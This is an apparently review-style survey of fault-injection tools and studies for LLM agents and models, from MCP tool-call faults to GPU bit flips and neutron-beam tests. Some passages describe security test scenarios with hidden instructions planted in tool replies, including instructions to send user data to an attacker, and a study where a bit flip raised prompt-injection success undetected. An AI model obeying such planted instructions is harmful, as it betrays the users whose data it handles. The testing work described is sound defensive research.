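A service mesh also does not reproduce some of the ways agents' tools report errors. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between AI applications and the servers that provide tools. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), an MCP server can mark a result as failed with a flag called isError, and the application should pass that flag to the model. A rejected web request does not reproduce this flagged result. Some MCP servers also run on the same machine as the agent and exchange messages with it directly,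 so there is no network traffic to intercept.

### How MCP-Injector works

MCP-Injector is a proxy designed for this protocol, which Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built and tested. It behaves as a tool server towards the agent and as a client towards the real server, so neither needs any changes. Each tool call goes through four stages:

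1. **Observe.** MCP-Injector reads the tool's name, the arguments and the context of the call.
2. **Decide.** It selects a fault from a weighted list, or continues one that is already in progress. A fixed random seed makes these choices repeatable as long as the agent makes the same calls.
3. **Act.** It forwards the call, withholds it or alters the reply.
4. **Record.** It writes what it did to a log.

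There are six fault operators, plus a setting that passes everything through unchanged and so provides a fault-free baseline.

| Operator | What the agent receives | Share of the fault mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit error | An error message | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | The real reply, with about 35% of the words replaced by random values of the same type | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Nothing | 8.2% |
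| Invalid output | The real reply, converted to the wrong type of data | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | The real reply, 30 seconds late | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | The real reply, with a character changed in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table for four. The agent calls the restaurant's booking tool, which would normally return "Booked: table 12, 4 guests, deposit 20 euros."

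To simulate an explicit error, MCP-Injector returns an error message and never contacts the restaurant. The agent can see that the call failed, so it can try again, look for another tool or tell the user.

When MCP-Injector simulates an incorrect output, the call goes through and the restaurant books the table, but MCP-Injector changes about three of the eight words in the reply. If those happen to be the numbers, the agent might read "Booked: table 31, 9 guests, deposit 57 euros." Nothing marks this as an error, so the agent may pass it on to the user or cancel a booking that was correct. If MCP-Injector changes ordinary words, the reply may be obvious nonsense. Real wrong answers, such as last week's price, are often more believable. The injector in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) comes closer to these because it can replace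 the right answer with a plausible wrong one.

With a silent drop, MCP-Injector neither forwards the call nor replies. In the experiment, the connection times out after 60 seconds, and the agent has no indication of whether the restaurant booking was made. Retrying is harmless because the original call never reached the server. In real systems, a reply can also go missing after the server has done the work, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes. Retrying would then book a second table, and MCP-Injector's silent drop cannot reveal that mistake.

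MCP-Injector also cannot cut a reply short or leave out part of a result, even though incomplete information was the most common problem in the audit of scientific tools. An earlier tool, *ReliabilityBench* (2026), can return partial results, but its users set how often faults occur by choosing a preset profile.

MCP-Injector also makes each fault permanent, transient or intermittent, and counts its duration in tool calls. A transient fault affects a single call, while an intermittent one stays in place for several calls but affects only some of them. If the booking error is transient, the agent can book the table by trying again, but if it is permanent, every retry fails.

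### Where the fault mix came from

Iannillo and colleagues based the mix on 1,774 public GitHub repositories of MCP servers. From each, they collected up to 200 recent bug reports and proposed code changes, with their discussions. After removing duplicates, build problems and non-English discussions, they had 57,240 threads. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to sort the threads by type of failure and by persistence, which cost about $800.

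The model classified 42,411 threads as describing no failure and another 1,005 as describing a failure of unclear type or persistence. The remaining 13,824 threads determined the mix of failures, with each combination of type and persistence weighted by its share of those threads. For example, permanent explicit errors accounted for 9,075 of them, so their weight is 65.6%.

Two researchers checked 117 threads by hand. They agreed closely on the type of failure (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and fairly closely on persistence (0.80). As described, these figures compare the two researchers with each other, so they don't measure how often the language model was right. The sample also included at most five threads from each combination, so five threads represent all 9,075 permanent explicit errors and another five represent the 42,411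 threads with no failure.

It is also unclear how many of the reported failures would have reached an agent. An overlapping team (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) started from the same 1,774 repositories for *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*. They inspected a random sample of 100 items that their filter had identified as bug fixes, and 80 were general programming problems unrelated to MCP. After further filtering, they read 2,016 threads and confirmed 833 as faults that affected a running MCP server. The two studies filtered their threads differently, so the 80% can't be applied directly to the 13,824 failures behind MCP-Injector's mix, but some of those failures probably have little to do with tool calls.

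The threads determined how often MCP-Injector selects each fault, but not how severe the fault is. Bug reports rarely include how long a delay lasted or how much of a reply was wrong, so Iannillo and colleagues chose the 30-second delay and the proportions of altered words (8% and 35%) themselves.

Intermittent faults combine measured and chosen values. The researchers wanted the share of faulty calls to match the share of recurring failures that were intermittent, so they used

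a ÷ (a + d) = I ÷ (I + P)

where a is the chance that a fault starts on a given call, d is the chance that it stops, and I and P are the numbers of intermittent and permanent threads. They set d to 0.3 by hand. For explicit errors this gives a = 0.3 × 669 ÷ 9,075, or about 0.022.

The finished MCP-Injector program uses these numbers differently from the formula. It selects an intermittent fault, keeps it active for 4.3 calls on average, and triggers it on each call with probability a. An intermittent explicit error therefore occurs only about 0.1 times per selection, so most selected errors never occur.

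### How realistic the mix is

By weight, 91.3% of the mix is permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. This is roughly what one would expect from bug reports, because people are more likely to report a tool that fails every time than one that works on the second attempt. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call the mix a stress profile. They also say its shape is in line with a study of 520 software faults from space missions, but the agreement is not very close. In that study, 61.4% of faults were consistently reproducible, about 30 points below the mix's permanent share.

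Developers may also fix many reported faults before an agent goes into service. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), about 88% of the faults concerned server settings or the configuration between a server and its tools or host application. Developers would often notice these while setting up the agent.

Records of agents at work suggest that many failures are brief or easy to work around. *RECEIPT* (2026) covers six developers' use of coding agents over three months. Of 91,469 tool calls, 108 (about one in 850) contained a timeout marker, and some of those were loops the agent had written to wait for unfinished work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examines an agent that worked with ServiceNow, a business software platform. Tool errors were about as common in its successful tasks as in its failed ones, so the agent generally recovered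 from them.

Lasting failures also happen. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 internet-facing MCP servers were unreachable about three days after researchers first confirmed them, although many of these were probably short-lived deployments. None of these sources measures the full mix of failures that agents encounter in real use, so they can't show how far MCP-Injector's mix is from it.

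The faults that agents received in the experiment were even more one-sided than the mix. Of 1,905 injected faults, 99.5% were permanent, six were intermittent and three were transient. MCP-Injector typically selected a permanent fault on the agent's first tool call and repeated it on every later call. The mix may follow the bug reports, but each fault applied to all the tools available for the task, so a typical run simulated a server on which every tool had broken in the same way. Many real bugs affect only one tool.

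### The 1,350-run experiment

Iannillo and colleagues gave agents 25 tasks created with MCP-Bench, a benchmark for tool use. The agents used two of OpenAI's openly available models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and three agent frameworks, LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and MCP-Bench's own. An agent framework is software that runs a model in a loop and passes it the results of its tool calls. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times under each of three conditions: without the proxy, with the proxy passing everything through, and with the proxy injecting faults. This made 1,350 runs in total. A language model scored the answers out of 10, and unfinished runs scored zero.

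Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23. Agents still finished 93% of runs with faults, compared with 98% without, but their answers were much worse. No fault occurred in 12% of the runs in the fault condition, often because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs, the score fell by 67% rather than 60%.

Much of this fall was probably unavoidable, because no agent can look up live data when all its tools are broken. Scores fell by 97% on a task about current trends in video games, but only by 19% on unit conversions, which a language model can do without tools. The scoring also rewarded the wrong behaviour in some cases. One agent did every conversion without calling a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Another reported that it could not reach a map search tool, offered to try a different approach, and scored zero on every measure. Most users would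 probably prefer that honest report to an unsupported guess. A score of 3.23 therefore shows how much of the work the agents completed, but is a poor measure of how sensibly they handled the failure.

The experiment found no clear difference in fault tolerance between the larger and smaller models. With faults, the larger model kept an estimated 0.9 percentage points less of its fault-free score than the smaller one did. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 39 points worse to 37 points better for the larger model, so the experiment could have missed a large difference. The larger model also finished fewer of the runs with faults (91.1% compared with 95.6%), but about half of that gap also appeared in runs without faults, and the rest could be chance.

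LangChain lost the least from faults, though the evidence is weak. Its advantage over MCP-Bench's framework was barely statistically significant, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. MCP-Bench's framework also made more tool calls, so it received 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for OpenAI's framework. MCP-Bench's framework switched to a different tool after 68% of failed calls, which was little use because the other tools usually had the same fault. Switching is a sensible response when only one tool is broken.

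The nine temporary faults were too few to show how agents cope with a brief interruption. Each task relied on a single server, and both models came from one family. The result on model size may not apply to the much stronger models now in use.

### Changing one reply with AgentCheck

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) alters a single tool reply and holds everything else constant. It first runs an agent with its real tools and records their replies. It then runs the agent again and plays back those replies, with one changed. If the agent now makes a call that has no recorded reply, the call goes to the real tool. A developer can add a fix and repeat the run with the same fault to see whether the fix works.

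| Group | Faults |
| --- | --- |
| Tool execution | Timeout; server error; permission denied; renamed or missing field |
| Data quality | Out-of-date value; conflicting values from two tools; answer to a different question; empty result |
| Security | Hidden instruction in a reply; hidden instruction in a tool's description; false claim; instruction to send user data to an attacker |

Mazumder and Lia wrote or adapted ten scenarios for each of the twelve faults and tested five agents. The best agent handled 105 of the 120 scenarios correctly and the worst handled 77. On average, the agents passed 92% of the tool-execution scenarios and 92% of the security scenarios, but only 48% of those with bad data. In one scenario, a user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, along with the year. Three of the five agents presented the figure as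 current.

The data-quality faults, which caused the most trouble, have the weakest evidence of realism. Mazumder and Lia adapted 56 scenarios from two earlier benchmarks and wrote the other 64 themselves, including all 40 with bad data. They advise treating the data-quality findings as a hypothesis. The suite gives every fault the same weight, so a score out of 120 does not estimate how often an agent would fail in real use.

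AgentCheck's faults are also very short, which makes retries look more effective than they would often be in practice. On the weakest agent, which used the Llama 3.3 model, automatic retries raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. They did the same for denied permissions, which Woo and colleagues class as an error that repeating the call cannot fix. The retry apparently works because AgentCheck alters only one reply, so the next call succeeds. MCP-Injector has the opposite bias, since its faults hardly ever go away. A developer could therefore conclude that retries solve most tool errors after testing with AgentCheck, but that they are nearly useless after testing with MCP-Injector.

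Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios, got identical results, and concluded that any difference between two runs comes from the fault. But their own figures suggest some noise. The Llama agent passed 77 scenarios when they compared agents but 72 in the baseline for testing fixes, and its passes on server errors fell from 8 to 5. Small differences between agents or fixes may therefore be noise.

### Faults in model calls and in messages between agents

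Some applications divide a task among several agents, and faults can then occur in the messages they exchange. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool built for such applications. Developers mark the points in their code where agents send messages, call tools or call a language model. At each point, llmmas-otel records what happens and can inject a fault. Unlike MCP-Injector, it requires some changes to the application's code, but it covers more kinds of communication.

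It can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents. It can also make calls to tools and to the language model run slowly, time out or return malformed output. Tool calls can fail because the tool is missing, and model calls can fail because of a network error or because the application has sent too many requests. These faults don't include a well-formed but false answer from a tool.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tested only one-second delays, either in the first call to the model or in the first message between two agents. In a small two-agent demonstration, these made runs 1.1 and 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, the average increases were 48 and 59 seconds, and the medians were 14 and 7 seconds. The researchers interpret this as a small delay spreading through the system. But agents take different paths from run to run,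 and a few unusually long runs could account for much of the average increase. The experiment shows that the tool can inject a delay and measure what follows, but not which faults occur in real systems or how often.

| Tool | What it can disturb | Can it give a readable but wrong reply? | Basis for its faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Istio | Requests between services | No | The engineer's choice |
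| MCP-Injector | Tool calls | Yes, through random changes | 13,824 failures reported on GitHub |
| AgentCheck | Tool replies and descriptions | Yes, written for each scenario | 56 scenarios from earlier benchmarks and 64 new ones |
| llmmas-otel | Messages, tool calls and model calls | Only by shortening a message | The developer's choice |

Zhou and colleagues studied message faults on a much larger scale, with 100 tasks, three models and three arrangements of agents. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault reached its target, 80.2% failed. In two of the arrangements, the agent that makes the final decision receives a result by only one route, and about 3% of runs succeeded. In the third, that agent also receives a direct copy of the result, and 53.0% succeeded. Switching to this arrangement made 19% to 27% of failed runs succeed, compared with less than 5% for switching to another model.

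The advantage of the direct copy depends on where the experiment places the injector. The copy branches off before the injector alters the result, so the fault never reaches it. When Zhou and colleagues applied the fault to both routes in a follow-up test, every run failed. In practice, a second route helps only if whatever damages one message is unlikely to damage the other.

The harm also varied with the task. In the arrangement with the direct copy, corrupting a message's content made 99.6% of online-shopping runs fail but only 3.1% of programming runs. Leaving out part of the content made 53.0% of the shopping runs and all of the programming runs fail. An agent system's tolerance of message faults in one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to its tolerance in another.

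Zhou and colleagues also tested whether low-level network faults, such as lost or damaged packets, produce the faults their injector imitates. In 3,600 runs, 36.0% of the network faults had no visible effect on the messages agents received. A fixed network delay caused a late message in 58.3% of cases and a timeout in the other 41.7%. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message. An injector that garbles messages is therefore a poor imitation of a noisy network, and wrong content is more likely to come from the software that produces or handles the messages.

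## Bit flips written into a running model

To imitate a hardware fault inside a model, researchers often use injectors that work within an AI framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow and overwrite numbers in the model's weights or in the outputs of its layers. These injectors are fast and work with many models, but they can only imitate faults that end up as wrong numbers in those places. Researchers usually inject one or two random bit flips, a choice based more on convenience and precedent than on comparisons with failing chips.

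### Copying the computation graph

The first version of TensorFlow turned a program into a graph in which each node is an operation, such as addition. It did not allow changes to the graph once it was built. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) gets around this by making a copy of the graph whose operations can produce faulty results.

Suppose a program adds a and b and multiplies the sum by an input. TensorFI makes its own copies of the addition and multiplication and connects them to the same a, b and input. The program uses the original operations in a golden (fault-free) run and switches to the copies when a fault is injected. If the fault is in the addition, the copied addition returns a wrong sum, while the copied multiplication works normally. The user can choose to flip a bit in the sum, replace the sum with a random number or set it to zero. Random numbers caused fewer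 wrong predictions than bit flips, probably because they were closer to the correct values.

The copied operations are written in Python and can't use TensorFlow's optimized code, so injecting a fault made programs 21 to 131 times slower. For ResNet, an image classifier, 50 predictions took 300 seconds, compared with under 4 seconds without injection. TensorFI also assumes that a fault damages only the output of the operation where it occurs, never the model's weights. According to Yu and colleagues, its successor, TensorFI2, can corrupt weights and doesn't use a copied graph.

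### Hooks

PyTorch offers an easier method called a hook, a function that a user attaches to a layer and that PyTorch calls just before or after the layer runs. Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues chose hooks in *PyTorchFI* after considering two alternatives. Inserting an extra fault-injecting layer after every existing one would have meant altering each network. Editing PyTorch's own code might have required separate versions for different processors and repairs after each new release. With hooks, an injection added less than 10 milliseconds to a prediction. In one set of experiments, the team flipped more than 100 million bits in six image classifiers, one flip per prediction, and slightly under 1% of the flips changed the model's answer.

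*Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) explains that a model's weights exist before it runs, so a tool can overwrite them in advance without hooks. The tool does need a hook to change a layer's output, because that output doesn't exist until the layer computes it during the run.

### How LLMFI places a fault

LLMFI, the tool that Huang and colleagues built for language models, uses hooks for both. In a typical layer, each output y is a sum of inputs x multiplied by weights w:

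y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

LLMFI imitates a fault in the circuits that do the calculation by using a hook that runs after the layer and flips a bit in one output. The flip itself affects a single pass through the model. LLMFI imitates a fault in memory by using a hook that runs before the layer and flips a bit in one weight. The layer then uses the wrong weight for every token (a word or part of a word). The size of the resulting error depends on the input. If a flip turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768 and the matching input is 0.01, the output is too high by about 328, but if the input is zero, the output is still correct.

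A language model consists of a stack of similar blocks, 28 to 32 in the models Huang and colleagues tested. LLMFI lets the user specify a block, a layer within it or a smaller part, as well as the bit to flip, and picks at random whatever the user leaves unspecified. Developers divide and label their models differently, so LLMFI finds the requested part by matching patterns in the parts' names.

LLMFI can also control when a fault occurs, because it runs the model one step at a time. It can inject a fault during the prefill stage, when the model processes the prompt and stores intermediate results in GPU memory. These stored results are called the key-value (KV) cache, and the model uses them so it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for every new token. LLMFI can also inject a fault in the next step, which produces the first token of the answer, or in any later pass of the decode stage,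 where the model uses the latest token and the cache to produce one more token.

LLMFI makes its runs repeatable by always choosing the token the model scores highest, a method called greedy decoding. This makes its simulations somewhat less realistic, because the decoding method affects how much damage a fault does. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found that computation faults did less harm to written answers when the model tracked several candidate texts at once than when it decoded greedily.

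LLMFI adds 10% to 15% to the running time. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Phi-3.5-mini took 780 to 840 milliseconds per prompt without it and 870 to 920 with it.

### Which stages, layers and bits are most sensitive

Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight chat model and Google's Gemma 7B on seven reasoning, two multilingual, two mathematics and two programming tasks. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, show the main pattern. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three models.

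| Stage of the fault | BoolQ, computation fault | BoolQ, memory fault | HumanEval, computation fault | HumanEval, memory fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 83.71 | 83.71 | 42.43 | 42.43 |
| Prefill | 82.81 | 82.05 | 40.18 | 38.23 |
| First token | 79.47 | 83.12 | 38.48 | 37.43 |
| Later decoding | 83.71 | 83.71 | 41.99 | 41.85 |

Computation faults did the most harm during the first token on both tasks. Memory faults did too on HumanEval, but on BoolQ they did more harm during prefill, when the model applies the wrong weight to the whole prompt rather than only its last token. On BoolQ the first token is the answer, so a later fault cannot change it. On HumanEval, memory faults, which leave a weight wrong, again did more harm than computation faults, which corrupt a single output. Huang and colleagues report maximum losses of 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01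 points on tasks with written answers, but these are also averages over the three models. Gemma lost 5.3 points on HumanEval, about a sixth of its correct answers.

The first-token result comes from a stage that LLMFI creates artificially. Ordinary software produces the first token in the same pass that reads the prompt, whereas LLMFI runs an extra pass on the last prompt token alone. In a 500-token prompt, the last token accounts for roughly 1/500 of the work, so a random computation fault would rarely hit it. The average harm from real faults while a model reads a long prompt is therefore probably closer to the prefill row than to the first-token row.

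The figures for later decoding, in contrast, may understate the damage. Huang and colleagues chose the faulty pass at random from up to 512 on HumanEval, and many answers end well before that, so some faults may have landed where they could do no harm. When they injected faults at set passes instead, early faults did more lasting damage than later ones. In one mathematics problem, most of the passes they tested tolerated nearly every fault, but faults in two passes lowered accuracy by up to 10%. They suspect that such passes produce tokens the rest of the solution depends on, such as a number used in the next calculation.

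Differences between blocks were small. With Phi on ARC, accuracy was between 81.3% and 82.2% for faults in the first 29 blocks and about 80.3% for faults in the last three, where few calculations remain to dilute an error. This pattern may not hold generally. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in GPU instructions and found that the first block was by far the most sensitive in Llama 3.2 3B.

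In the last block, faults did the most damage in the layer that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one, cutting BoolQ accuracy by 7 to 10 points, depending on the model. They did the least damage in the layer that expands the list. Huang and colleagues conclude that expansion spreads an error thinly while compression concentrates it. This fits their results, but they compared only a few kinds of layer, which differ in more than size.

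The top exponent bit was the most dangerous one to flip, as floating-point arithmetic suggests. Models with weights rounded to whole numbers withstood flips best, because those weights have no exponent. Flips in the KV cache lowered ARC accuracy by less than one point on average, but layer 9 of Phi was a weak spot. Accuracy was 73.3% when the flips fell in that layer's cache, compared with 82.5% for layer 8.

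Two studies that used the same kind of injector reached different results on models that divide their weights among "experts" and use only a few for each token. Sun and colleagues found such a model more vulnerable than an ordinary one on multiple-choice tasks, because a fault can change which experts the model uses. Huang and colleagues found their expert-based model about as resilient as an ordinary one to computation faults and more resilient to memory faults, because many corrupted weights belonged to unused experts. Each study compared only one pair of models, so neither result is strong evidence about expert-based models in general.

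How well a defence performs in tests also depends on which faults the injector simulates. Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token twice and comparing the results. In their tests, this caught 82.2% of harmful computation faults and increased the time to the first token by 3.4%. It would usually miss a corrupted weight, because both attempts would use the same wrong value and produce the same token.

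### Two wrong bits in an agent's model

Tests of single answers end with the model's output, but an agent acts on its output, sees the result and continues, so a faulty output may lead to further mistakes or give the agent a chance to correct itself. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left it wrong for the whole task, while the tools and the rest of the software worked normally. They ran each of 218 tasks 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one, for a total of 6,814 runs.

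The tasks came from three benchmarks. HomeBench tests commands to smart-home devices. AgentDojo tests whether tool-using agents can resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data the agent reads. Agentic Misalignment puts a model in situations where it could choose a harmful action. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, and the researchers also tested Qwen3.8-27B and Granite 4.1 30B. Only AgentDojo gives an agent several turns, so all the evidence on recovery comes from it.

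Some faults caused a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its length limit. This happened in 1.3% to 11.3% of the faulty AgentDojo runs, depending on the model. No agent recovered, because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. Agents did recover from some badly formed tool calls, for example by noticing that nothing had changed and issuing a corrected call, or by comparing the call with the tool's specification and finding the mistake. The recovery rate was 24.4% for Qwen3.6, 25.9% for Qwen3.8 and 3.3% for Granite.

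Some of these bad calls may not have come from the flipped bits. The reported rate of malformed calls was 61.4% for Qwen3.8 but 2.3% for Granite, and it is hard to believe that one wrong weight among 27 billion disrupts tool calls so often. The rates cover only runs with faults, so they don't separate errors caused by the flipped bits from the model's ordinary mistakes.

Faults also made the models write more. On HomeBench, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, while average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Across the three benchmarks, output grew by 38.0%. Runs with token storms accounted for 96.0% of the extra tokens, and no AgentDojo agent recovered from a storm. Most of the extra output therefore came from failures, although Rubey and colleagues attribute it to agents recovering from faults.

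Other faults were harder to notice because the model still wrote fluently and produced a valid command, but it misread a number, changed a payment without justification or sent a report to the wrong person. An intermediary that checks only the format of tool calls would let these errors through. Rubey and colleagues give examples but leave measuring their frequency to later work.

On average, faults changed the success rate of prompt injections by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the model, but a single fault could have a much larger effect. The researchers took one fault that had led to a successful attack, put it back into Qwen3.6 and ran all the AgentDojo tasks. Attacks succeeded 43.0% of the time, up from 31.0%, and in the tasks involving the messaging service Slack the rate rose from 57.0% to 92.0%. The agent completed its ordinary tasks as well as before, so a routine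 check of its work would not have revealed the problem. Because the researchers chose a fault that they knew had led to a successful attack, the result shows that such faults exist but doesn't show how common they are.

The evidence on harmful choices is weaker. In Agentic Misalignment, the share of runs with harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6 but fell slightly for the other two models. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

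### What hooks cannot reach

A hook can access the numbers that enter and leave a layer, but much of a chip's circuitry handles other tasks. Schedulers decide which calculations run next, and control logic tracks the current instruction and moves data. A fault in either can make a program skip work or hang. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), which used electromagnetic pulses to disturb a real AI chip, notes that simulated flips in weights and layer outputs cannot reproduce a corrupted program counter, the register that holds a processor's place in its instructions.

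Flipping bits in values through a hook also cannot simulate wrong memory addresses. When Chai and colleagues flipped bits in GPU instructions, many runs crashed, and more than 90% of the crashes came from causes such as an address outside the permitted range or a register that did not exist. Of 200 silent corruptions, 11% came from address errors, in which the GPU read from or wrote to the wrong place. A hook-based study misses these crashes, so it will tend to underestimate how often hardware faults stop a model.

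The KV cache that LLMFI can corrupt is an array in the GPU's main memory, not one of the small hardware caches that hold copies of recently used data. A flip in a hardware cache affects every calculation that reads the copy until the chip replaces it. LLMFI can make a single output wrong or keep a weight wrong for the whole answer, but a cache fault often affects more calculations than the first and fewer than the second. Hooks also bypass error correction, so a tool that uses them can write the wrong number that would remain if the protection failed, but it can't test whether the protection would have worked.

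GPU programs often merge several operations into one for speed, and hooks cannot change the intermediate results inside the merged operation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* altered the inputs to GPU instructions instead of injecting faults at the software level, because software-level faults do not spread through the calculation realistically.

### The case for one or two random flips

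Speed is the strongest argument for injecting faults at this level. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, high-level fault models can run 10,000 to a million times faster than low-level ones. Sun and colleagues injected over 13 million faults in about 4,800 GPU-hours, or little more than a GPU-second each. Chai and colleagues could not test whole datasets at the level of GPU instructions, because summarizing a single passage took trillions of them.

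Hooks are also portable, so researchers can use the same tool to test models from several companies without knowing how the chip works. Detailed simulators, however, lag behind the newest GPUs because manufacturers keep those designs secret. Hooks also let researchers choose exactly which bit to flip and when, so they can repeat one fault under different conditions, as Rubey and colleagues did with the fault that weakened Qwen3.6.

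None of this shows that the flips are realistic. Sun and colleagues used two flips to simulate memory faults because the error correction in modern GPUs repairs a single wrong bit, and Rubey and colleagues followed them. But the common form of protection that Ko and colleagues describe still detects two wrong bits, and the program then usually stops. With this protection, the fault in the agent study would normally crash the program instead of letting the task continue with a wrong weight. The experiment better matches memory without such checks, or errors that the checks miss.

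The right number of flips is also uncertain. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave each bit in a model's weights a chance of flipping instead of fixing the total. Their tool, LLMEI, marks the bits to flip on a map of the weights and then flips them all at once. They cite typical error rates of 10^(−12) to 10^(−11) per bit for protected data-centre memory and 10^(−10) to 10^(−8) for on-chip memory. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, so it would average 0.1 to 1.3 flips at the rates for protected memory and 13 to 1,280 at the on-chip rates. One or two flips are therefore reasonable for protected memory but perhaps far too few for on-chip memory. The on-chip numbers may be too high, however, because on-chip memory holds only a small part of such a model at any moment.

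More flips also change the kind of failure. At low error rates, the corrupted answers that Wen and colleagues collected were mostly fluent but illogical. At intermediate rates, some mixed languages or broke off early, and at high rates most were gibberish. On programming tasks, all the corrupted answers were gibberish above a rate of 10^(−9), or about 128 flips in a model of that size. A study limited to one or two flips could miss this shift.

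Placing flips at random is also a simplification, since exponent bits flipped less often than mantissa bits in the simulated GPU faults of *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. Neutron beam tests can check the single-flip assumption against real hardware, but the language-model studies justify their fault models largely by citing earlier studies that used the same ones. Reusing these models makes results easier to compare, but it is not evidence that real faults match those models.

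## Corrupting GPU instructions, checked against a neutron beam

An injector that works on GPU instructions can reach much of what hooks miss, including memory addresses and the intermediate results inside merged operations. Researchers have compared one such tool, NVBitFI, with real chips in a neutron beam. Injecting single bit flips greatly understated how often an object-detection network went wrong, and predictions based on the tool's results included far too few crashes.

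### How NVBitFI changes an instruction

A GPU runs a program as a series of kernels, small programs that each do one job, such as multiplying two matrices. Each kernel runs in many threads, which carry out the same instructions on different data. A thread keeps the numbers it is working on in registers. A typical instruction reads some registers, does a calculation and writes the result to another register.

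The documentation for NVIDIA's *NVBitFI* describes an experiment along these lines:

1. Run the program without a fault and save the output (the golden run).
2. Run it again and count the instructions that each kernel executes.
3. Pick one executed instruction in one thread at random, and choose a type of error.
4. Run the program with extra code after that instruction. The extra code overwrites the register that holds the result.
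5. Compare the output with the golden run.

NVBitFI doesn't need the program's source code, which is useful for AI because neural networks rely heavily on libraries that NVIDIA supplies already compiled. It builds on *NVBit*, a library that inserts code into a compiled GPU program and recompiles it as it runs. It is also fast, because the program runs on a real GPU and NVBitFI alters only the kernel that contains the chosen instruction.

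The standard errors are one flipped bit, two flipped neighbouring bits, a random value and a zero. Even one flipped bit can change a value drastically. When Chai and colleagues injected errors into language models with a modified NVBitFI, one flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37, which later instructions used in their calculations.

NVBitFI can only change values that instructions can read or write. It can't inject faults into the circuits that schedule instructions or the buffers that hold data on its way to and from memory.

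### Why one fault can corrupt 32 threads

NVIDIA GPUs group threads into warps of 32, and a scheduler issues each instruction to a whole warp for all its threads to execute together. A fault in the scheduler can therefore damage all 32 results, while a fault in the circuit that does one thread's arithmetic damages only one. The scheduler and the shared units that fetch and decode instructions are also hard to protect with error-correcting codes or spare hardware (Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and dos Santos, 2023).

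*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) therefore added two warp-wide errors to NVBitFI. One replaces a result in all 32 threads with random values, and the other replaces it with zeros. The idea came from *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection* (2021), which simulated a GPU's registers and data paths to find how faults in shared circuits affect instructions. The modified NVBitFI injects the errors that those simulations suggest a faulty scheduler would cause, rather than injecting a fault into the scheduler itself.

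Simulating the circuits directly would be more exact but far too slow. According to Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, testing one matrix-multiplication set-up that way would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years.

### What a neutron beam adds

Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce neutrons, some of which reach the ground. Occasionally a neutron hits a chip and flips a stored bit or causes a brief pulse of current in a circuit. At sea level only about 13 neutrons an hour pass through each square centimetre, so a single GPU would take far too long to produce enough errors to study.

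A beam experiment speeds this up by placing a working GPU in an intense stream of neutrons with energies similar to those in the atmosphere. Unlike software injectors, the neutrons cause physical faults in the chip's circuits, so the experimenters don't have to guess what a fault looks like, and they reach the schedulers and buffers that NVBitFI cannot. A beam experiment can also measure how often errors occur, while NVBitFI can only show what happens after a fault.

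Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used two beams, ChipIR in Britain and LANSCE in the United States. One program restarted the neural network if it stopped responding, and a remote-controlled switch restarted the whole computer if that froze too. They kept errors below one per 1,000 runs, so that two neutrons would rarely cause errors in the same run. This makes it possible to scale the results down to natural conditions:

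errors per hour in normal use = (errors counted ÷ neutrons per cm² in the test) × 13

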